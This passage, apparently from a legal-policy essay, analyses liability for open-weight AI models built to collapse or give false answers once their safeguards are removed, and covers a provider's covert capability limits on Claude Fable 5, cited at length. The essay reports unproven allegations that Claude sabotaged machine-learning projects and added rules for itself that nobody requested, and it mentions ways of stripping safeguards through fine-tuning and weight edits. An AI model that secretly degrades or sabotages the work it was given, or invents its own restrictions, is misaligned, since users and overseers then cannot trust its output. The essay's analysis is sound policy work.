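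Ramakrishnan points out a gap in the law when nobody intended the fraud. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that swindles a customer, existing doctrine gives the developer no duty to protect the customer's money. Ramakrishnan would create a duty to take care not to release a model whose behaviour would be fraud if a human did it. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court took a step in this direction by allowing a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded outsiders. The case for such a duty is strong for a model built to falsify its output, because its developer trained it to mislead.

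German law already allows a broader claim under section 826 of the Civil Code, which covers purely financial loss if the defendant caused it intentionally and in a way that offends good morals. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice applied it to Volkswagen, whose hidden software reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Intent requires only that the defendant foresaw the harm and accepted it. A provider that publishes a mechanism after watching it break harmless fine-tuning would therefore be at risk, though the injured firm would still have to show that this was immoral and not merely careless.

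A claim for interference with property looks weaker. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California required some impairment of the claimant's computer, but a collapsed model leaves the computer working. English law limits conversion, the tort of treating someone else's property as one's own, to physical things.

The firm could also rely on implied terms. Implied promises about quality usually come with a sale, so they rarely help someone who paid nothing. A better argument is that a person who grants a right must not then make it worthless. In *British Leyland v Armstrong* (1986), the House of Lords refused to let a car maker use its copyright to stop a competitor from making replacement exhaust pipes, because owners had a right to repair their cars. Later judges have read the case narrowly. American contracts contain an implied duty of good faith, which forbids one party to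 deprive the other of the agreement's benefits. Both ideas fit a case where the licence allows modification but a hidden mechanism ruins the result, though the firm would still have to overcome the licence's disclaimer.

### What an open licence can disclaim

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute the licensed work. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Models* lists both among the permissive licences that disclaim liability. Several well-known open models also come without a warranty or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover claims against the user, according to Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models*. The MIT licence excludes liability for any claim, whether in contract, tort or otherwise. The Apache licence is almost as broad but makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent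 acts". Under that exception, the firm would argue that the mechanism was deliberate, and the provider would reply that the false trigger was an accident.

American courts routinely enforce disclaimers in software licences, even non-negotiable ones, as Musser notes. They are much less willing to enforce them when the harm is intentional. Under California's Civil Code, people cannot contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury either, though it can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

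In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A business can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable, and a court may well find it reasonable for a free model. The Act exempts contracts so far as they create or transfer an interest in copyright, which gives a licensor an argument that these limits don't apply, but nobody can disclaim liability for their own fraud.

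German law doesn't let a party exclude liability for intentional harm in advance. In standard contract terms, a provider also can't exclude liability for gross negligence or for negligent bodily injury. A blanket disclaimer like the one in the MIT License is therefore likely to fail in Germany. The provider may still get some protection from the law on gifts, which many German lawyers apply to free software by analogy. A donor is normally liable only for intent and gross negligence. But a donor who deceitfully conceals a defect must pay for the resulting damage, and a hidden trigger could well be such a defect.

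### What the injured patient must prove

The licence's disclaimer protects the provider much less against a claim by the patient, who still has to prove that the provider owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

Duty is the easiest part of a negligence claim to establish in the United States, where anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally has to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks this duty applies even to releasing open weights without a commercial motive, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds. Courts have already allowed claims over software errors that led to physical injury, including one about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart. In England and Wales, the patient harmed by the modified model would start from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which makes manufacturers responsible for products that reach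 the consumer unchanged and without a reasonable chance of inspection on the way. The provider would argue that the firm changed the model and could have tested it. The patient could answer that testing is little use when the provider has made the errors hard to find.

Breach depends on what a reasonable provider would have done. It would at least have fine-tuned the model on lawful data from fields close to the dangerous one, checked the answers, and told people what it found. It would also have responded to complaints. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that an automatic search suggestion violated someone's rights. A provider of open weights can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can correct the download page and stop offering the faulty version.

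Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer that a developer was careless from the model's clearly flawed behaviour alone, without expert evidence about how the developer trained it. This would help a patient who knows only that the model gave a wrong dose. Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because their findings become evidence against them. A developer might therefore avoid an audit like Russinovich's, which found that some false answers might be more dangerous than correct ones. A court can reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless in itself.

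Causation is harder, because ordinary models make mistakes too. If $r_1$ is the error rate of the defended model after modification, and $r_0$ is the rate of an undefended copy modified in the same way, the chance that the defence caused a particular error is

$$P=\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}$$

This assumes that the defence adds errors without preventing any. A civil court usually asks whether causation is more likely than not, so $P$ must exceed one half, which means the defence must more than double the error rate. In Russinovich's tests on hazardous requests, the defence raised the error rate from 2 to 86 per cent in Gemma 4 31B, so $P$ is about 98 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent, so $P$ is only about 38 per cent. A patient injured by an error from gpt-oss-20b would probably need further evidence, such as the undefended copy's answer to the same question. The patient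 would also need error rates for questions about doses, which nobody has published.

American judges sometimes relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be sure that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court still upheld the damages award because the excessive dose had increased the chance of this kind of harm. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency in cases against AI developers. A patient could argue that false answers about doses are careless precisely because someone may take the wrong dose.

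The provider will also blame the firm, the hospital and the nurse. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The developer shouldn't have to pay for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to distrust the university. The hospital example is different if the firm fine-tuned the model carefully and the provider's own mechanism produced the error. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, if a defendant's conduct was careless because another person was likely to act in a certain way, that person's act doesn't excuse the defendant. The firm's modification is such an act, so it wouldn't break the chain of causation. The provider would have a much better defence if the firm had noticed strange doses and sold the product anyway.

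Legislators may settle some of what the provider owes. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, several states, including California, New York and Vermont, have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for the misuse or modification of their models.

### How to divide responsibility between provider and modifier

*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the law shouldn't treat fine-tuning as ordinary use, because it changes a model's capabilities and risks. Responsibility would depend on who had control. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the process, have to disclose risks and keep records, and be liable for their data and for new capabilities they should have foreseen. In most cases this rule would shift responsibility towards the fine-tuner. When the provider has hidden a mechanism in the weights,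 the same rule should shift some responsibility back to the provider, because the fine-tuner controlled the data but only the provider knew what the data might trigger.

Hacker and Holweg propose a test that is easier to apply, which compares how the original and modified models answer the same questions. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is liable. If the original also produces it at a statistically significant rate, the original provider is liable. Both are liable if both contributed.

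Comparing a model before and after modification works well for ordinary faults but badly for protective degradation, which by design appears only after modification. A court that compared Russinovich's defended Qwen3-14B before and after safety removal would blame the modifier for the whole increase in false answers, even though the provider had trained the model to behave this way. The court should instead compare the modified model with the kind of undefended copy used to calculate $P$.

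Hacker and Holweg make an exception for a provider that fails to give adequate instructions or warn about known limitations, and that exception would normally cover a hidden mechanism. They also suggest a voluntary public store of original models, so that people can run the comparison. For a design like Fool's Gold, the store would need the undefended version, which the provider has to keep secret from attackers. Confidential disclosure to a neutral third party, which Hacker and Holweg also suggest, would suit this case better.

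### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build it into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The Act lists details such as the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and training data. It doesn't mention hidden mechanisms, but a tendency to fail after fine-tuning is clearly a limitation. The provider can protect its trade secrets, which might justify withholding the exact trigger but probably not concealing that one exists.

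Many open models are exempt from this duty. A model qualifies if its free and open-source licence allows modification and its weights and basic information about its architecture and use are public. Models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful ones, are not exempt. As with the product liability directive's exemption, a model built to break when modified may not qualify, though the provider could reply that the AI Act's exemption depends on what the licence allows.

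Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a fine-tuner also generally becomes a provider of the model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the Welsh firm would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold, which is more than any hospital's discharge notes contain. The firm would still be the provider of its own product, which may bring separate duties.

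Hacker and Holweg, who wrote about the Commission's threshold while it was still a proposal, think computing power alone is a poor test because a small amount of bad data can greatly change a model's behaviour. They would also require a "consequence scan", a structured check of what might go wrong and for whom. Under their test, someone who removes safeguards by changing the weights would normally become a provider, whereas the threshold would rarely apply to that person. They would treat a new provider as a new manufacturer under the product liability directive.

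The Act's preamble limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself, such as adding the new training data to the existing documentation. The firm can't document a mechanism that nobody has told it about. If the original provider broke its duty to inform the firm, German law might allow a civil claim, because it lets people sue over breaches of statutes that protect individuals. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is one of these statutes.

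### When the person who removed the safeguards sues

People who remove safeguards are not necessarily wrongdoers, since the MIT and Apache licences do not forbid it. Someone who removes the safeguards from a model under one of those licences to write violent fiction has not broken the licence, and neither has a safety tester with permission. Both have the same claims as other fine-tuners, though the economic loss rule will usually prevent them from recovering wasted computing costs in negligence.

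Even if the licence forbids safety removal, breaching it may not defeat a claim for personal injury. In *Les Laboratoires Servier v Apotex* (2014), the United Kingdom's Supreme Court held that infringing a patent was not the kind of wrongdoing that bars a claim, and breaching a software licence seems no worse. The same court said in *Patel v Mirza* (2016) that judges should consider the purpose of the law the claimant broke, any competing public policies, and whether refusing the claim would be proportionate. A person who only wanted fewer refusals and then followed a false medical answer might therefore recover some damages, though the court could reduce them because the claimant was also careless.

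Someone building a weapon would almost certainly recover nothing. In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), a teenager injured his hands while making a pipe bomb and sued over the supply of the gunpowder. New York's highest court rejected the claim because the injury resulted directly from his own seriously illegal act. Katko's theft of old jars was much less serious, and the danger came from the spring gun. A poisoner injured by a false instruction is much closer to the teenager in *Barker* than to Katko.

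### A worked allocation

Suppose the Welsh firm fine-tunes a free model, and the result gives a false dose. The firm has to discard the model, wasting £20,000 of computing and losing £100,000 through the delay. The patient suffers £500,000 of harm. The firm could have tested the model better, and the nurse should have questioned the dose. The table assumes the patient can prove causation and uses invented sums and shares of blame.

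| What happened | Shares of blame for the injury (provider / firm / hospital) | Provider bears | Firm bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider tested carelessly and gave no warning, but did not commit fraud | 60 / 30 / 10% | £300,000 | £270,000 | £50,000 |
| The provider knew the mechanism affected medical models and fraudulently hid this from the firm | 80 / 15 / 5% | £520,000 | £75,000 | £25,000 |
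| The download page clearly warned against medical fine-tuning, and the firm ignored it | 10 / 80 / 10% | £50,000 | £520,000 | £50,000 |
| The firm had removed the safeguards in breach of the licence, and the provider gave no warning | 30 / 60 / 10% | £150,000 | £420,000 | £50,000 |

In the first row, the firm bears its own £120,000 financial loss because of the economic loss rule, even though the provider was mostly to blame. That rule doesn't bar claims for fraud, so in the second row the provider pays this sum too.

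What each party pays at first may differ from these final shares. In England and Wales, the patient can normally collect the full £500,000 from any one of the three, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. If the firm has gone out of business, the provider may end up paying the firm's share too. Many American states instead limit some or all defendants to their own shares, so the patient there could lose the part the firm can't pay.

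## Check whether the degradation was disclosed

In the Welsh hospital example, a clear warning on the download page moved most of the cost from the provider to the software firm. The closest real case concerns Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Nobody outside Anthropic had the weights or modified them, and the degradation depended on what a user asked about. The episode is therefore good evidence of how people react to hidden degradation, but poor evidence of what a mechanism in released weights would do.

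### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, its report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the controversy to page 13, where Anthropic wrote that it would make the model less effective on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic openly passed risky requests about biology or hacking to a weaker model, but the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), said the safeguards for AI development would "not be visible to the user".

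Anthropic named three methods: changing the user's prompt before the model processed it, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. It did not say that any of these would plant errors. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it expected Claude to "still respond helpfully". The methods it described were closer to giving a deliberately half-hearted answer than to falsifying one.

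The company estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Those few organisations could still be heavily affected. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, and all the affected requests came from that small group, at least 30 per cent of the group's requests would have got weaker answers. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers send more requests than most customers. A provider of open weights could not make even this rough estimate, because it can't see how people use the model.

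Critics objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was appalled that Anthropic would limit his access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, which would increase its lead. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, feared that the limits would slow medical research that depends on AI.

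Only Lambert's complaint was mainly about secrecy. Howard and Neyshabur objected to the restriction itself, and a notice would not have satisfied them.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company restricted the model because it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. Its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. According to the company's statement on the reversal, quoted by Willison (2026), it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand users probing for its limits, whereas an invisible one can be narrower.

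On 10 June the company told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restriction but made it visible. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests now went to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user saw a message saying so. Developers who connected their own software to Claude got a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have the weaker model answer instead. Anthropic warned that it might wrongly flag more requests. One user reported in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and noticing only because of the message, since the answers were still good enough.

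Anthropic's original argument deserves a serious answer, because a visible safeguard that catches more innocent people is not obviously kinder to them. Let $f_h$ be the false-trigger rate of a hidden safeguard and $c_h$ the average cost of each false trigger, and let $f_v$ and $c_v$ be the same quantities for a visible one. The visible safeguard does less harm to innocent users if

$$f_v c_v<f_h c_h$$

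Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible safeguard has five times as many false triggers as a hidden one. An engineer loses one hour to each visible false trigger, because the engineer sees the message and uses another tool. An engineer loses 40 hours to each hidden one, looking for a fault in the wrong place. The visible safeguard then does one eighth as much harm as the hidden one. Anthropic's choice would have been right only if hidden errors did little harm, and people who can't see an error usually can't limit the harm it does.

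The company replaced the card's original wording on 11 June and noted this in a changelog. Anyone who later has to prove what a provider disclosed needs the version from the relevant date. Outside writers had copied this passage, but a small provider's download page may get less attention, so the provider should archive each version itself.

### The allegations of November 2026

Suspicion returned after 9 November, when Anthropic announced upgraded Fable and Mythos models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). This time the company disclosed a limit in the launch post, which Breunig (2026) quotes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. During training, Anthropic had held back some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. In those areas the new models performed at about the level of its Opus 5.5 model. Anthropic added that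 it did not alter related abilities, including ordinary machine-learning research, while serving the model to users.

On 24 November the developer Pietro Schirano alleged that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Three days later a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and the other with a Google model and trained it for 4,000. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports Astropulse's claim that Claude had damaged every project it worked on, and that removing its changes made one program run 1.6 times faster. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, alleged that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

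Anthropic denied all of this. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes its spokesperson Edwin Arbus as writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He suggested that some of the reports described "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during a long task. Users could ask it to review and remove those rules. He also acknowledged that the hidden limits in June were a mistake.

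Nobody has established that the allegations are true. Breunig found only screenshots and second-hand accounts, with no complete session records or repeatable experiments. Some users had asked Claude whether it had sabotaged them and received an apology, but Breunig points out that models apologise under pressure even for good work. A benchmark of AI development ranked Fable 5.2 below GLM-5.3, a rival model, but that result fits the limits Anthropic had announced, so it is not evidence of secret ones. Breunig had also seen other companies' models, including some with their safeguards removed, make undisclosed changes to several parts of an experiment.

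Anthropic's denial isn't proof either, since no one else can inspect the training and the servers. A fair test would compare the suspected model with an undefended copy and have someone score the results without knowing which model produced them. Outsiders can't run that test on a hosted model.

Anthropic's earlier secrecy made its denial harder to believe. Breunig thinks the trust is gone among people who work at the forefront of AI. A provider that hides a mechanism should expect the same problem, because users who find out about it may blame every ordinary bug on another hidden mechanism.

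### Apple's slowed iPhones

iPhone owners had long suspected that Apple slowed older phones to sell new ones. In December 2017 the developer of a speed-testing app published scores from many phones that fell into distinct slower groups after particular software updates. Apple then admitted that it had been slowing some phones with worn batteries since an update that January. It gave a different reason, which was that a worn battery could not always supply enough power at peak moments, and the phone might suddenly shut down.

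Preventing shutdowns is a respectable aim, and slowing the phones may well have helped many owners. But owners who didn't know about the slowing couldn't tell that a new battery would restore the speed, and might have bought a new phone instead. Apple apologised, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and later added a setting that let owners turn the slowing off.

| Claim or penalty | Sum |
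|---|---|
| American class action by iPhone owners, settled in 2020 | At least $310 million, with a maximum of $500 million |
| Settlement with more than 30 American states, 2020 | $113 million |
| French consumer authority, 2020 | €25 million |
| Italian competition authority, 2018 | €10 million |

The American settlements don't establish a rule because Apple did not admit wrongdoing in them. The French penalty is more instructive because it was for failing to tell owners that an update could slow their phones. A provider of self-disabling weights could likewise have a good reason for the mechanism and still face a claim for not disclosing it. Apple changed phones that people had already bought, whereas a mechanism in published weights is there from the start. The provider can therefore warn people before they commit to the model, which makes silence harder to excuse.

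### The FTC's proposal

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. A practice counts as deceptive when it would probably give reasonable customers a false impression about something that matters to their choices. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply this test to what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The law firm FKKS (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that AI companies market their products as giving the best answer they can, so a company misleads its customers if it secretly steers the model away from a correct answer to serve another aim.

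The proposal distinguishes this from hallucinations, which are mistakes caused by a model's technical limits. A model that falsifies its answers clearly isn't hallucinating in that sense, because its developer trained it to be wrong. Collapse is harder to classify. Nonsense doesn't appear accurate, so a deception claim would have to focus on what the provider said about fine-tuning. The FTC's examples mostly concern ideology, but Inside Privacy (2026) describes the theory as covering "undisclosed ideological or other objectives", which could include safety. The FTC also argues that complying with a state law is no defence to a federal deception claim, so a provider could not count on excusing hidden degradation by saying that a state had required it.

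Under the proposal, a company could avoid liability with a clear and conspicuous disclosure. A disclosure in the terms of service would not be enough, and it would have to be more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from what users expect. A disclosure on page 13 of a 319-page document would probably fail that standard.

Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. A final statement would only tell companies how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5. It would not be binding law, and judges would interpret the Act for themselves.

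Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They mainly object that it would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. They compare it to the FTC telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, a paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. They also argue that language models have no neutral state to return to, since developers must make value choices to turn a raw model into a useful one. They add that the FTC has no power to override state AI laws in this way, and that the vague standard would let officials informally pressure developers.

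These objections are strong when people disagree about the right answer, as they do about historical injustice, but much weaker when a mechanism changes the dose of a drug. The dose is a checkable fact, and the same model without the defence provides a baseline. The three groups accept that the government can sometimes require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, and that the FTC can act against specific false claims about a product. "This model gives false answers after someone removes its safeguards" is a factual statement about a product, so a duty to disclose it could survive even if the policy statement doesn't.

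The FTC may not need the statement. Documentation that invites fine-tuning but omits the mechanism could support the firm's fraud claim, and it could also be a deceptive product description under existing law. The deception claim is strongest for people who read the documentation, and the nurse in the hospital example never did.

### What a useful warning contains

A warning is useful if it lets people work out whether their own project is at risk. It has to name the kinds of change that trigger the mechanism, including lawful changes that triggered it in testing. It should also list the important uses the provider never tested. "We tested nine kinds of harmless fine-tuning, all in English" is much more useful to the Welsh firm than "we found no problems".

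The warning must describe the failure as well as the trigger. A developer told only to look for nonsensical output would miss the partial damage that a SEAM model can suffer. The provider should explain how to check a modified copy, whether further training can repair it, and where to report a suspected false trigger. If testing showed that a certain change always ruins the model, the warning should say that the change "will" ruin it, not that it "may". The judge who found Apple's warning about unlocked iPhones ambiguous did so partly because it used the word "may".

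If a provider put the same vague warning on all its published models, to hide from attackers which ones contain a mechanism, honest developers would have no way to choose a model without one. Over time, they would probably ignore the warning.

Disclosing the degradation does not require publishing the training examples, the mechanism's location in the network or the exact point at which it activates. Anthropic's replacement safeguard for Fable 5 is a reasonable precedent, because users learn that it has acted and roughly why, but not how to avoid it. A hospital contractor with a legitimate need for more detail could get it under a confidentiality agreement.

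### Whether the warning travels with the model

On sites such as Hugging Face, a model's description is a separate text file, often called a model card. Someone who uploads a derivative can write a new card or leave it blank, so the warning can be lost each time the model is copied or merged. The injured man in *Ilott v Wilkes* knew about the spring guns, but a person who downloads the third copy of a derivative may not know there was ever a warning. The three groups that replied to the FTC suggest model cards as a constitutional form of disclosure, but they cite research that found the cards vary a lot in how informative they are.

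A provider can write the licence so that anyone who redistributes the model must pass on the warning. Apache 2.0 already requires people to pass on certain attribution notices, but a safety warning may not count as one, so the provider would need to add an explicit term. Careful companies would probably comply, but people who have already breached the licence by removing the safeguards are less likely to.

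The provider could also store the warning inside the weights file, since common formats have room for text about the model. Anyone who copies the file then gets the warning too. However, software that converts or compresses the model may discard this text, and a hospital product would not normally display it.

The most direct method is to train the modified model to print the warning in its answers. Russinovich's marker experiment suggests this is feasible. The warning can then reach the nurse, who sees neither the licence nor the file. But the experiment tested specific prompts, so a provider would need to test whether the warning also appears in answers about doses and survives merging, compression and more fine-tuning. An attacker could also try to remove it. Still, this is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on everyone in the chain passing the warning on.

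### Whether disclosure defeats the defence

Security engineers generally prefer systems that remain secure when an attacker knows how they work. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only the key has to stay secret. Protective degradation often doesn't meet that standard, but how much disclosure weakens it depends on the design.

Disclosure weakens a collapse mechanism relatively little, because a person who knows that a model contains SEAM still can't easily train it on harmful examples without damaging it. The warning may encourage them to look for another method, such as the weight edits that already succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts. But the method is in a published paper, so a capable attacker can learn about it anyway. A warning may also deter someone less skilled, which a secret mechanism cannot do.

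Disclosure weakens the built-in shut-off much more because, according to Katz and colleagues, an informed user could find and disable it fairly easily. If a provider can protect the public only by hiding a mechanism that breaks everyone's fine-tuning, that suggests the provider needs a different mechanism.

Falsification falls somewhere between them. A general warning doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, and may help the defence by making an attacker doubt all of them. But it also gives the attacker a reason to look for an undefended copy, or to leave the weights alone and use a clever prompt. With such prompts, Russinovich's decoys were no more common than the original model's ordinary mistakes. A provider can fairly say that disclosure weakens the defence, but secrecy would leave innocent users of derivatives exposed to the confident falsehoods that Russinovich worried about, with no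 reason to check an answer before acting on it.

Anthropic's argument about probing is also weaker for open weights than for a hosted service. A company that hosts a model can notice repeated probing and suspend the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep a clean copy, modify another and compare them as often as they like without the provider knowing. Secrecy therefore gives little protection against a patient expert. It has more effect on people who don't know to look for degradation, most of whom are ordinary developers.

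### A model notice

This notice is for an imaginary model with a collapse mechanism, and the test figures are invented. For a model that falsifies its answers instead of collapsing, the provider should replace the second sentence with "If someone removes its safeguards, it will give false answers by design, and nothing will mark them as false."

> Read this before you fine-tune or merge this model. We trained it to lose its general abilities when someone trains it to give harmful answers. Lawful training can also cause this, as it did in 4 of our 300 lawful test runs, all of them on toxicology data. We did not test clinical dosing or any language except English. A damaged copy may still write fluently. Compare your modified copy with the original on questions from your own field whose answers you know, and repeat the comparison after any further training. If the copy does worse, do not use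 it for medical or other safety-critical work. More training is unlikely to repair a damaged copy. Go back to the original file, and report the problem to the address on this page. We will reply even if you cannot share your data. If you share a modified copy, name this model as its source and include this notice in full.

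## Set the proportionality limit and apply it to three releases

A mechanism can do too much harm for its purpose even if its provider publishes an honest notice. No statute or ruling sets a limit for weights that fail when modified, so the standard below is a proposal. It combines a European ruling on game consoles with the test that British judges apply when a government restricts someone's rights.

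### Nintendo's consoles

Nintendo put a recognition system in its DS and Wii consoles and an encrypted code on its game cartridges and discs. A game without the code would not start. This blocked pirated copies, but also independent programs that infringed nobody's copyright. PC Box, an Italian company, sold "homebrew" programs by independent developers and devices that switched the system off. When Nintendo sued in Milan, PC Box argued that Nintendo's real aim was to keep people from playing music and films on the consoles.

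European copyright law forbids the sale of devices designed to get round an "effective technological measure". In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the leading ruling on how far that protection goes, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that Nintendo's system could be such a measure. But the court held that the law protects a measure only if it is suitable for preventing copyright infringement and goes no further than necessary. The Milan court hearing the case therefore had to decide whether another measure would interfere less with lawful activities "while still providing comparable protection". It had to consider the cost, practicality and effectiveness of the alternatives, none of which had to be perfect. It could also examine how often people used PC Box's devices for piracy and how often for lawful purposes.

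In 2015 the Milan court found that Nintendo's measures were fully proportionate and that people used the devices mainly to play pirated games, according to Nintendo's own press release, which appears in My Nintendo News' *Nintendo Wins Important Court Ruling To Protect Security In Its Consoles* (2015). A measure can therefore block some lawful uses and still be proportionate, at least when most use is unlawful.

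Favale (2015), in *A Wii too stretched*, thinks the ruling puts a heavy burden on the copyright owner, who has to show that pirates outnumber lawful users and that no less intrusive measure would work. Favale also notes that the judges said little about how to compare the importance of different uses, as opposed to their number. This gap matters for AI models because counting users would settle little if 50 people fine-tuned a model for poison control and 500 did it to get ruder jokes.

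The ruling applies to weights only by analogy. Its test determines whether copyright law will help an owner against people who circumvent a protection measure. An owner who fails the test loses that help but does not automatically owe anyone damages. A separate directive covers measures that protect computer programs. The judges could apply the general copyright directive to Nintendo because a video game contains pictures and sound as well as a program, but weights contain no pictures or sound. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

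Lawyers can also disagree about how effective the milder alternative has to be. SCL's *Game Over for Excessive TPM* interprets the ruling as requiring the least intrusive of several "equally effective" measures. That reading favors providers, because hardly any milder measure will be exactly as effective as a collapse mechanism. But the judges used the word "comparable", which seems to allow an alternative that protects slightly less well.

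### The four-part test

The four-part test that Bauer describes for private law has a fuller version in British public law. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down an order telling financial institutions not to deal with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) sets out the questions that Lord Reed drew from a Canadian case, *R v Oakes*:

1. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
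2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the objective?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have achieved the objective without "unacceptably compromising" it?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the benefit, counted only "to the extent that the measure will contribute" to the objective?

The court confirmed the four-part form in 2025, as Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) explains.

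Lord Reed's wording is more precise than the usual summary. Under it, a somewhat less effective alternative still counts, as long as the loss of effectiveness is acceptable. When a provider weighs the risk of a biological attack against the harm its mechanism does, it can count only the part of that risk that the mechanism removes.

The search for a milder measure can also go too far. The American judge Harry Blackmun observed that a judge "would be unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of something a little less drastic in almost any case. Lord Reed added that thinking of one is even easier for a judge who ignores practicalities and cost. A reviewer of AI weights should therefore reject a design only in favour of a tested alternative that the provider could reasonably afford.

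### Seven questions for a reviewer

1. What interest does the mechanism protect? Judge this from what triggers it, whatever the provider calls it. Protecting lives justifies more than protecting revenue. Bohlen and Burns thought it clear that no interest in mere property could equal the interest in "life and limb".
2. Does it work? Ask for tests by outsiders who know about the mechanism and are trying to defeat it. Don't count attackers who would simply switch to another model.
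3. Would a milder measure protect nearly as well? Start with the mildest response in the table below and stop at the first one that gives comparable protection.
4. How often does it misfire? Ask for a separate rate in each lawful field close to the dangerous one, because an average can hide a very high rate in a small field.
5. Can the injured person undo the harm? A clean original file is little help if the same lawful training will ruin it again.
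6. Does it reach outsiders? Follow the derivative to the people who rely on it. Section 816, the American model rule on remote shut-offs, forbade a shut-off that would seriously endanger public health even when the customer had agreed to the power.
7. Did the people at risk get notice while they could still act on it?

A mechanism that protects no lawful interest, or does not work, fails at once because there is nothing to weigh against the harm. Otherwise the reviewer compares the harm with the extra protection that the design gives over the next milder one. Two estimates are useful here:

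$$\text{financial loss}=F\,c\qquad\qquad \text{injuries}=K\,u\,r$$

$F$ is the number of false triggers in a year, and $c$ is the loss each one causes the fine-tuner. $K$ is the number of damaged copies that people use without noticing the damage, whether or not the person who made the copy was innocent. $u$ is the number of innocent users per copy, and $r$ is the chance that the damage injures one of them. The estimates should stay separate, because adding burns to lost computing time would require putting a price on a burn.

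The proposal also contains one absolute limit. A provider should not publish a mechanism that is likely to injure outsiders who can't tell that the model has failed. This is stricter than the ordinary balancing test because these people never accepted the risk and can't protect themselves, while the provider is usually the one estimating the benefit.

### From a warning to damage outside the model

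| Response, mildest first | What a legitimate user loses | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A minute of reading | Always acceptable |
| Refusal | An answer, which the user can look for elsewhere | Acceptable for any lawful purpose |
| Missing capability | One field of knowledge, from the day of release | Acceptable for safety if related abilities survive |
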